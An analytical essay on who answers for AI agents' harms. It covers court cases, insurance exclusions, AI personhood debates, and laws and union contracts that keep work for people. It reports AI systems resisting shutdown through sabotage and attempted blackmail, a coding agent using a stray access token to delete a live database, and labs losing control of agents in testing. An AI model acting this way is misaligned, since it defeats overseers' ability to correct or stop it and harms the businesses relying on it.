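If the people on call at OpenAI fail to stop an agent in time, their managers can ask them why and discipline them, and anyone harmed can sue the company. None of these measures works on the agent. Many people, including the financial executive who told Deloitte that the machine will never be accountable, expect organisations to keep humans for this reason even after agents become better at the work.

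Someone can be held accountable only if they are identifiable, could have acted otherwise, and have something to lose. An agent has little to lose because it owns nothing. A court could order its deletion, but the developer can start another copy in seconds. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. The prospect of deletion may therefore affect what some models do, but it could teach them to hide mistakes instead of avoiding them.

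A company meets all three conditions because it has a name and an address, its managers decide what its agents may do, and it can pay. It can't go to prison or lose a medical licence, and it needs a person to testify about what happened. But most lawsuits are about money, and in those it matters more to the injured party that the company is solvent than that an employee is guilty.

### From the customer to the insurer

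Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

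In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to the customer, who reasonably relied on the chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

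Only Air Canada had to pay. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He did not blame any employee, although one had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. The decision mentions neither a developer nor an insurer. Air Canada might have had a claim against whoever supplied the chatbot, but legal fees would probably have exceeded the C$812 at stake.

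Rivers also made two C$10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour. By his own line items, the damages should have been C$670.88. A calculator would have avoided these errors, but Rivers's name is on the decision, so Moffatt knew who was responsible for them. An employer could likewise need people to answer for decisions long after it stops needing them to get the decisions right.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 in a case about Google's AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

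These systems only gave information, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity* a US appeals court considered one that acts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, while the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Amazon sued under the main federal anti-hacking law and won an order blocking the assistant in March 2026.

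On 4 August the appeals court lifted the order. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. They considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", so the user was the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's law blog, reports that they applied the same reasoning to a broader California law. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

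In both cases the software was considered a tool through which somebody else had acted. But Rivers held the company that ran the chatbot responsible, while the appeals court attributed the access to the customer. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray stress that the result depended on how Perplexity had built the product. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers with no user watching. The anti-hacking law also requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human telling it to.

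Developers can be liable too. PYMNTS, a trade publication, describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software was legally an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable alongside them. Plaintiffs can also argue that an AI agent was defectively designed or that its developer failed to warn users about its limits.

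Often several parties could have prevented the harm. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with its login credentials. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the live database. PocketOS could blame Anthropic for the model or Cursor for the coding tool. Either could reply that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it.

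Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still argue that others share the fault. Suppose an agent's mistake leaves someone with $100,000 in medical bills, and a jury finds the firm using it 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the victim 10%. The victim can recover $90,000 and, because medical bills are a financial loss, California lets them collect all of it from whichever defendant can pay.

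The law firm Baker Botts traces the reasoning behind California's law to a principle IBM set out in 1979, that a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. California's legislators agreed that a computer can't be held accountable, but they let it decide and made the people and companies behind it answer for the result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis that state law already made people liable for managing their property carelessly. A company can satisfy all of these rules by paying damages, whether it has 200 employees or none.

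### Rules that require a person

Other rules do require a human. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a "natural person", which excludes AI systems and other companies. But a board can have just one director, who may also sit on other boards. A firm whose work is all done by agents could therefore comply with one human director and no human staff.

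Delaware's courts would expect that director to set up some way of learning about serious problems and not to ignore what it reveals. But they hold directors liable only for something close to bad faith, so a director who reads the agents' monthly summary and asks a few questions is probably safe from liability.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. Employers and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028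 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't say how many decisions one person may oversee. Its strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Professional rules attach a name to a particular piece of work. The table gives the smallest number of people who could satisfy each rule.

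| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fewest people needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware company directors must be human | In force | One per company, who may serve several |
| Chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts of companies listed in the US | In force | Two per company, or one who holds both posts |
| EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No general minimum per decision |
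| A lawyer must sign filings in US federal courts, unless the party has no lawyer | In force | One per filing |
| A named auditor must sign a company's audit in the EU and UK | In force | One per audit |
| Physician review in Utah's acne pilot | In force, loosening in stages | In the last stage, enough to read a tenth of cases, plus any with side effects or escalations |

The rules that require a doctor may be the least stable. Utah's acne pilot needed only an agreement with the state. Many licensing rules are much older than the technology, so legislators have never had to decide whether to require a doctor or only good treatment.

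### Signing for a machine

Whether requiring a human signature preserves real work for people depends on what the signer can check before signing. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The fine seems fair, because a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes.

A hypothetical insurance adjuster has forty seconds to review each of an agent's decisions, which is 90 an hour, or 162,000 in a working year of 1,800 hours. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, about 162 of those decisions will be wrong. An adjuster who catches a quarter of the errors still approves about 120 a year. When one of them ruins a claimant, the adjuster is on record as a trained professional who had the authority to reject the decision and approved it.

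In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this position after the crumple zone at the front of a car, which is designed to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts of Three Mile Island blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that a signal had been sent to close a valve, which was in fact stuck open.

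A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. An Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a show on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its safety practices. Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car in which she rarely had to intervene, and Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people do this kind of monitoring badly.

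Having a human director doesn't guarantee real supervision either. In 2011 a Cayman Islands court ordered two directors of Weavering, a collapsed hedge fund, to pay $111 million after they had signed documents for years without supervising anything. An appeal court reversed the award in 2015 because it did not consider their neglect wilful. Neither man was supervising an AI system, but people can approve things without checking them in any organisation that requires only a named person.

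In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it.

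Courts can examine what shaped a decision as well as whose name is on it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a German company that produced credit scores for lenders. The lenders formally made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If judges treated adjusters the same way, they would ask how long the adjusters had to decide, what information they could see, and what happened to colleagues who often said no.

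For now, an adjuster who signs takes on the risk without much control over it. People with a licence to lose will want higher pay to sign, or will refuse. An employer could then look for signers with less to lose, which would defeat the purpose of the signature.

### What insurers will cover

A firm can insure itself against its agents' mistakes. Until recently, many firms had such cover without asking for it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies paid for losses involving AI because they did not exclude it, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI".

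In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US insurance policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI is broad enough to include systems that produce text, images or code. Lyons expects disputes about what the exclusions apply to. If an agent drafts a safety manual, an employee edits it and a customer gets hurt, it is unclear whether the injury arose out of AI.

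*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) says that similar exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies and that most clients haven't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally makes much the same claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Her company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if people worry about these exclusions.

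Insurers that cover cyberattacks have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Losses without an attacker are more difficult. For example, a company might give an agent network access to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data. A policy that pays for break-ins may not apply, because nobody broke in. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

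Insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices, and, like a firm running many copies of one agent, they worry about failures that share a cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a $1 million loss caused by an agent. It needs about $5 million in reserve if the failures are independent, but $1 billion if every firm uses the same model and all of them fail together. Each firm's expected loss is $1,000 a year in both cases. If keeping the reserve available costs 8% a year, each firm would pay a premium of about $1,400 in the first case and $81,000 in the second.

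At $81,000, a firm might prefer to pay a person to check the work if the insurer lowered the premium. An insurer would do this only if the person caught enough mistakes, and an adjuster with forty seconds per decision does not. Insurers may instead give the discount for monitoring software. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and back the remaining risk with its own money. Munich Re, AXA XL and the specialist firm Armilla already sell cover for particular failures, such as false outputs.

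### California against OpenAI

Insurance and damages work best when someone can add up the loss. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over conduct whose possible harm is much harder to count. The suit centres on the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards while making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the public shares.

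Foreseeability matters because a company that could foresee the harm could have acted differently. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The most specific allegation, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards it has published since July.

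The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. The ordered changes could create a few monitoring jobs, though OpenAI has so far relied heavily on software for monitoring.

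Neither defendant is an individual. But in a June suit over harms to ChatGPT users, Florida's attorney general sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Florida Attorney General). Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. If officials pursue individuals at all, they seem likely to choose people near the top of a company, where one person can answer for every agent it runs.

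### Letting agents answer for themselves

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that some AI systems should be allowed to own property, make contracts, and sue people who wrong them. Their main aim is to prevent conflict between people and AI systems. People might shut down or change an advanced system whose goals differ from ours, and the system might harm people. Neither side can rely on the other's promises, so each may do best by attacking first, even though both would be better off at peace.

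Contracts and property rights would give both humans and AI agents something to lose by attacking each other. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking first would gain either side 50, while trade is worth 10 a year to each. If both value each year at 90% of the year before, trading forever is worth 100. Trade is then worth more than attacking, but only if each side can keep what it earns and a court will enforce the contracts.

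The same rights could make an agent accountable in a way it isn't now. An agent with money could pay damages, and the risk of losing that money could deter it from causing harm if it had goals that money helped to achieve. Legislators could then let it sign contracts in its own name and perhaps sit on a board. If agents could be directors, an agent-only firm would no longer need its one human director.

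An agent might cause far more damage than it can pay for. Suppose it has $20,000 and could spend $5,000 on a precaution that removes a 10% chance of $1 million in damage. The precaution would prevent $100,000 in expected damage, which makes it well worth taking from everyone else's point of view. But the agent can lose at most $20,000, so it faces an expected loss of only $2,000 and skips the precaution. If the accident happens, the victims recover 2% of their losses. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

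Companies could exploit the problem. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could use legal persons of this kind to shield themselves from liability. A firm might give each agent its own small bank account, withdraw the profits every night, and leave injured customers to sue an agent with little money to compensate them.

Pope Leo XIV made a moral version of this objection to AI scientists in October 2026. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

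Defenders of legal personhood for agents can reply that companies are legal persons too, and that shareholders aren't liable for debts their company can't pay. Legislators accepted that because it encouraged investment, and they added duties for directors and compulsory insurance for some risks. They could require an agent to be insured before it does business, and keep its developer and owner liable for anything the policy doesn't cover.

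That would protect victims, but so would requiring the owner to carry the same insurance without giving the agent any rights. Legal personhood therefore adds very little as a way to decide who pays. The better argument for it is Salib and Goldstein's argument about peace, which depends on AI systems having lasting goals of their own and enough power to threaten us. The Pope's objection is strongest where the agent's liability replaces its owner's and weaker where both are liable, though even then a manager would find it easier to blame the agent.

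Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. An AI system therefore can't own property in Utah, even though the state lets one prescribe acne cream.

### How many people this would keep in work

The number of jobs that accountability can support depends mostly on how long the law requires a person to spend on each decision. If the hypothetical insurer handles 100,000 claims a year with 200 adjusters working 1,800 hours each, they spend an average of 3.6 hours on a claim. Once an agent does the work, the number of people needed would vary widely depending on the rules.

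| What the law requires | Full-time adjusters needed |
| --- | --- |
| One person answers for the whole system | 1 |
| Forty seconds on every claim | Fewer than 1 |
| Twenty minutes on one claim in ten | About 2 |
| Twenty minutes on every claim | About 19 |
| Two hours on every claim | About 111 |

A rule that requires only a signature therefore couldn't keep all 200 adjusters employed for long. At forty seconds per claim, they could approve more than 32 million a year. The insurer would keep them all only if it had another reason, such as a union contract.

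The United States has roughly six million firms with employees and about four million doctors, lawyers and accountants. If each firm needed one full-time person to answer for its agents, and all of those professionals kept their jobs because someone must sign for the work, that would account for about ten million people, or about 6% of the roughly 160 million who work. This rough estimate leaves out pilots, engineers and others who sign for their work, but it is too high in other ways, since one person can answer for several firms and most professions could manage with fewer signers.

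These jobs might pay well. Catalini and colleagues expect high incomes for people willing to take on liability for what machines produce. They imagine firms in which people set the aims, agents do the work, and people check and underwrite the result. But they expect the group that checks and underwrites to shrink and become overstretched. Firms might even pay other companies to guarantee the results of their agents' work, in which case a few specialists could serve thousands of clients.

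Accountability would keep many more people in work if the law set a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of agents per supervisor. US aviation rules similarly require one flight attendant for every 50 seats. With a twenty-minute minimum per claim, the insurer would keep 19 adjusters instead of one, and each would have a fair chance of finding a mistake before signing off on the claim.

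## Customers, workers and laws that keep people in jobs

The insurer's 19 adjusters keep their jobs because somebody has to answer for the claims. People can also keep jobs because a family wants a human carer, voters object to a machine hearing confessions, or a union contract keeps machines out. To see how much work these reasons could keep for people, it helps to assume that agents do the job just as well for less money, since employers would otherwise keep people anyway.

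### What buyers will pay for a person

Chess engines have been far stronger than any human for about two decades, yet the 2024 world championship match between two people had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Spectators want to see what a person can do, so a stronger machine is no substitute. Machines are also no substitute for people in most sport and worship, and in much live music.

In other markets, buyers mainly want the result but may also care who produced it. A human seller can survive in these markets if buyers will pay enough extra to cover the higher cost of human work. If a portrait costs $200 from a painter and $5 from a program, the painter needs customers who will pay $195 more for a picture that looks no better.

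Experiments suggest that people value work more when they believe a human made it. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures labelled at random as the work of a person or of AI. People rated the pictures labelled as human work higher for beauty, profundity and worth.

The preference can disappear when people aren't told whether a human or an AI made something. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024) that readers did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. Readers who didn't know the source rated the AI poems higher, but readers gave a poem a lower rating when they were told it was AI-made.

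People can give a rating without spending any money, so a field experiment on actual sales is more informative. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned over 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

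Customers bought less partly because they assumed the chatbot knew less and cared less. The assumption that it knew less was about quality and could change as people get used to good agents, so the apparently enormous premium for human service could shrink. In a more recent experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 job applicants. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Most people don't want a job interview for its own sake, though, so this is weak evidence about therapy or teaching.

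People seem to prefer a human more strongly when they want human attention itself. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues labelled AI-written messages of support as coming from a person or from AI (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). Participants found the messages labelled as human more supportive, and generally chose a person when they wanted someone to share their feelings.

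This evidence suggests that the premium for human work depends on disclosure, though it gives no reliable figure for what buyers would pay when quality is equal. A seller who can charge human prices for AI work has a reason not to disclose it. Since 2019, California has barred companies from using a bot to deceive customers about its identity in order to sell them something. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, certifies books as human-written but relies largely on authors' honesty. Patients can see whether the nurse at the bedside is human, so a premium for human nursing is easier to sustain than one for human writing.

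### Klarna's partial return to people

Companies that think AI has gone too far often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Soon after its launch in 2024, Klarna's AI customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

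Klarna's return to human customer service was smaller than many headlines suggested, because much of the plan involved replacing some human agents with others. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left and was hiring only freelance customer service agents for its outsourcing division. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped that people working remotely "in an Uber-type of setup" would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna outsourced.

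Klarna's AI continued to take on more work. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved about $60 million, CXM (2025) reported. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that the company's headcount fell 47%, from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, because it did not replace people who left. Average pay for those who stayed rose by nearly 60%, so the jobs test and the pay test gave opposite results at Klarna.

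Klarna's case is weak evidence of a premium for human service, because Siemiatkowski complained that the AI's service was worse. If it improves, that reason for having people disappears. A survey cited by CX Dive found that 86% of customers valued empathy and human connection over a quick response. But the survey came from Five9, which sells call-centre software, and respondents gave up nothing by stating that preference. ITPro quotes Siemiatkowski predicting that human service will be "a VIP thing". That would preserve some jobs, but far fewer than having people answer every customer.

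### Jobs the public would close to AI

Even people who would never pay extra for a human may think it wrong to give a job to a machine. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) tried to separate this objection from doubts about AI's ability. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, who each rated a sample of jobs from 940 occupations. Participants first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost.

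The public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58% if AI became better and cheaper. People considered automating 12% of occupations morally repugnant, however good the AI was. For the remaining 30%, the public didn't support automation even with better and cheaper AI, but had no settled moral objection to it.

Clergy had the highest repugnance score, 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges, who decide disputes over things like benefits, scored 5.62, so the objection extends beyond care and worship. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* mentions fraud examination as another job where people resist AI that could do the work.

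The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. This is enough to distinguish occupations as different as clergy and clerks, but the exact position of most occupations is uncertain. The survey also measured what people approve of, and people often buy things they disapprove of. A parent who objects to AI childcare may feel differently if a nursery place costs $1,500 a month and AI childcare costs $50.

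Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ more white people and more women. Public resistance would therefore protect many people who are already fairly secure. Childcare workers are an exception, because public resistance to AI in their job is among the strongest but their median pay was about $15 an hour in 2024.

### How involved workers want to be

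Workers have preferences too, and these vary by task. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they did on a computer. Workers on balance favoured full automation for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey prompted them to think about job loss and enjoyment. In most of these cases, they wanted to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks.

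Shao and colleagues also used a five-point scale of human involvement. At level 1 the agent does the whole task alone, at level 3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at level 5 the agent needs continuous human involvement to function. Level 3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose level 5.

The researchers asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the rest, about a quarter. The experts already put computer programmers and travel agents, among others, mostly at level 1. They put mathematicians at level 5, but that judgement dates from early 2025 and models' progress in mathematics has since made it outdated.

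These figures overstate how attached workers are to their tasks. The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is largely a question about what AI can do. Many people who chose equal partnership may have thought that the agent would make mistakes. In recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy or reliability, 23% the loss of their jobs, and 16.3% its lack of human qualities. So fewer than 5% of all participants mentioned AI's lack of human qualities, the only one of these objections that would remain if agents became reliable and nobody's job were at risk.

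An employer can also ignore what workers want, as the five companies in Anthropic's interviews did when they dismissed people for refusing to use AI. Workers' preferences protect jobs mainly when workers can penalise an employer for ignoring them, which usually takes a union or a law.

### Contracts and statutes

The clearest case of workers protecting their jobs from automation is on the docks. In 2025, the International Longshoremen's Association ratified a contract covering about 25,000 workers at US East and Gulf Coast ports. It bars fully automated equipment and allows partly automated equipment only with job protections. West Coast dockworkers have a different contract that lets employers automate, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach already have.

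Film and television writers took another approach after their 2023 strike. Their contract let studios use AI, but AI output couldn't count as a writer's work when studios decided credit and pay. It also set minimum numbers of writers, generally at least five for a series of seven to twelve episodes, unless one writer wrote every episode. The actors' contract of the same year required consent and payment for digital copies of performers. Studios that wanted to use wholly synthetic performers had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

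| Rule | What it reserves | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract | Work that full automation would replace, for about 25,000 people | September 2030 |
| West Coast dockworkers' contract | Little, since employers may automate | July 2028 |
| Writers' contract of 2023 | Credit, pay and minimum staffing, for about 11,500 writers | May 2026 |
| Actors' contract of 2023 | Consent and pay for digital copies, for about 160,000 performers | June 2026 |
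| California's nurse ratios | One nurse for every two intensive-care patients or five on a general ward | None |
| Illinois law on AI therapy (2025) | Therapeutic decisions and communication with clients | None |

Union contracts can be strict because each covers one industry, but they last only a few years. The writers and actors both had to bargain again in 2026, when AI was much better than during their strikes.

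Statutes last longer but are harder to pass. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Laws that do pass may protect less than they appear to. Oregon banned the use of the title "nurse" for AI systems in 2025, but a hospital can comply by calling its agent something else. California's nurse-to-patient ratios, which date from 2004, protect nurses' jobs much better, though lawmakers wrote them for patients' safety. A hospital with ten intensive-care patients needs five nurses on duty, however much of their work agents do.

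### Chinese courts and dismissal

China has gone further than most countries in protecting employees whom AI has already replaced. Under its labour contract law, an employer may dismiss someone if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform. Companies argued that AI was such a change.

One of the cases concerned Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since 2009. The company automated the collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him that December. L&E Global's *China* (2026), a note from an alliance of employment law firms, reports that he won before an arbitration panel and two courts. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own decision and a foreseeable business risk, so it could not pass that risk on to an employee.

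A court in Hangzhou reached the same conclusion in April 2026. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the worker, Zhou, checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When models took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower job at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract, offering 311,695 yuan in compensation, about a year's pay. The court ruled that reassigning Zhou at 40% less pay was not reasonable and that the dismissal was unlawful.

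The authorities clearly want employers to notice this ruling. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that it was the third such ruling the authorities had publicised, and that they named it a model for later cases. Youth unemployment was about 17% at the time.

The rulings still leave employers several ways to cut jobs. KPBS (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court noted the company's grounds did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties", so a firm in real trouble may have a better case. A separate article of the same law allows collective layoffs because of major technological innovation, after the employer has tried to change people's contracts. An employer can also stop hiring or let fixed-term contracts run out.

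For an individual, the protection often only makes dismissal more expensive for the employer. Chinese law generally sets severance at one month's pay for each year of service and doubles it if the dismissal was unlawful, although the worker can ask for the job back instead. Without a cap, Liu's fifteen and a half years of service would be worth 31 months' pay. Someone with two years' service would get four months' pay, which an employer saving the whole salary would recover in four months. Breaking the rule therefore costs an employer much more for a long-serving worker than for a recent recruit, and the rule does nothing for people whom companies never hire.

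In October 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines that direct officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving high-impact AI projects, according to Zhang and Fan (2026) in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*. The guidelines also urge companies to give affected workers notice and help them find new jobs. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that they call for AI to be introduced first in dangerous work and sectors short of labour, and for limits on the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries. Most of these measures are encouraged rather than required, and the plan does not settle how retraining and income support will be funded. The guidelines also promote AI as a source of new jobs. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that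 over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

### How long protection lasts

Customers' preference for human workers can fade once they get used to a machine. When cinemas replaced their orchestras with recorded sound in the late 1920s, the American musicians' union spent heavily on advertisements that attacked "canned" music and showed robots playing it. Audiences got used to recorded sound within a few years. People took longer to accept automatic lifts, which existed by about 1900. Many passengers were nervous without an operator, and the job remained common for another half-century. The economist James Bessen found that of 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator was the only one that had since disappeared mainly because of automation.

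Some rules have lasted much longer than the need for them. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, although nearly every other state has long allowed it. Most residents say they like having attendants do it. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives under a 1937 agreement, although there was no coal to shovel, until a 1963 arbitration ruling let them remove most of those jobs from freight trains and yards.

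These cases show that people can stay in jobs for decades after a machine could do the work. They tell us less about the decisions test, because a fireman on a locomotive with no fire to tend had little to decide. The extra cost was also modest and spread over many customers. An attendant adds a few cents to a litre of petrol, whereas a law firm that kept people on work that agents could do for a hundredth of the cost would have to charge several times as much as its rivals.

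Competition matters most where the work can move. Drivers in New Jersey can't easily buy petrol from far away, and patients in Los Angeles need nurses who are there. But a studio can make a film in a country without a writers' contract, and someone in Illinois can discuss their marriage with a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy. Dock work is in between, because cargo for Chicago can arrive through New York, Canada or the West Coast. The dockworkers' contract is therefore safest while rival ports are not much cheaper.

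A rule covering the whole market is harder to undercut, but countries also compete with each other. China's guidelines would slow AI in labour-intensive industries, many of which export. If factories elsewhere cut their costs faster, Chinese officials will have to choose between protecting jobs from AI and protecting them from foreign competitors.

### How many jobs this could cover

Friis and Riley found that 12% of occupations are closed to AI. That is not the same as 12% of jobs, because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand. Official US employment figures can be used to estimate roughly how many people work in the closed occupations.

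| Group | US workers | Share of employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy, childcare workers, therapists, counsellors, judges and athletes | About 2 million | About 1% |
| Nurses, care aides and school teachers | About 13 million | About 8% |
| Dockworkers, writers and performers under the contracts that restrict AI | About 0.2 million | About 0.1% |
| Everyone covered by any union contract | About 16 million | About 10% |

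The first row is the safest estimate. The second assumes that the public feels about nurses and teachers roughly as it does about childcare workers, which is plausible but goes beyond the scores given here. The last row is an upper limit on what unions could protect if every contract restricted AI, and it includes many of the teachers and nurses already counted above.

About 9% of jobs might stay with people because of what buyers and the public want. Accountability might support another 6% or so, bringing the total to about 15%. Many of these jobs involve physical care, which robots can't yet do well, so for now people would keep them anyway.

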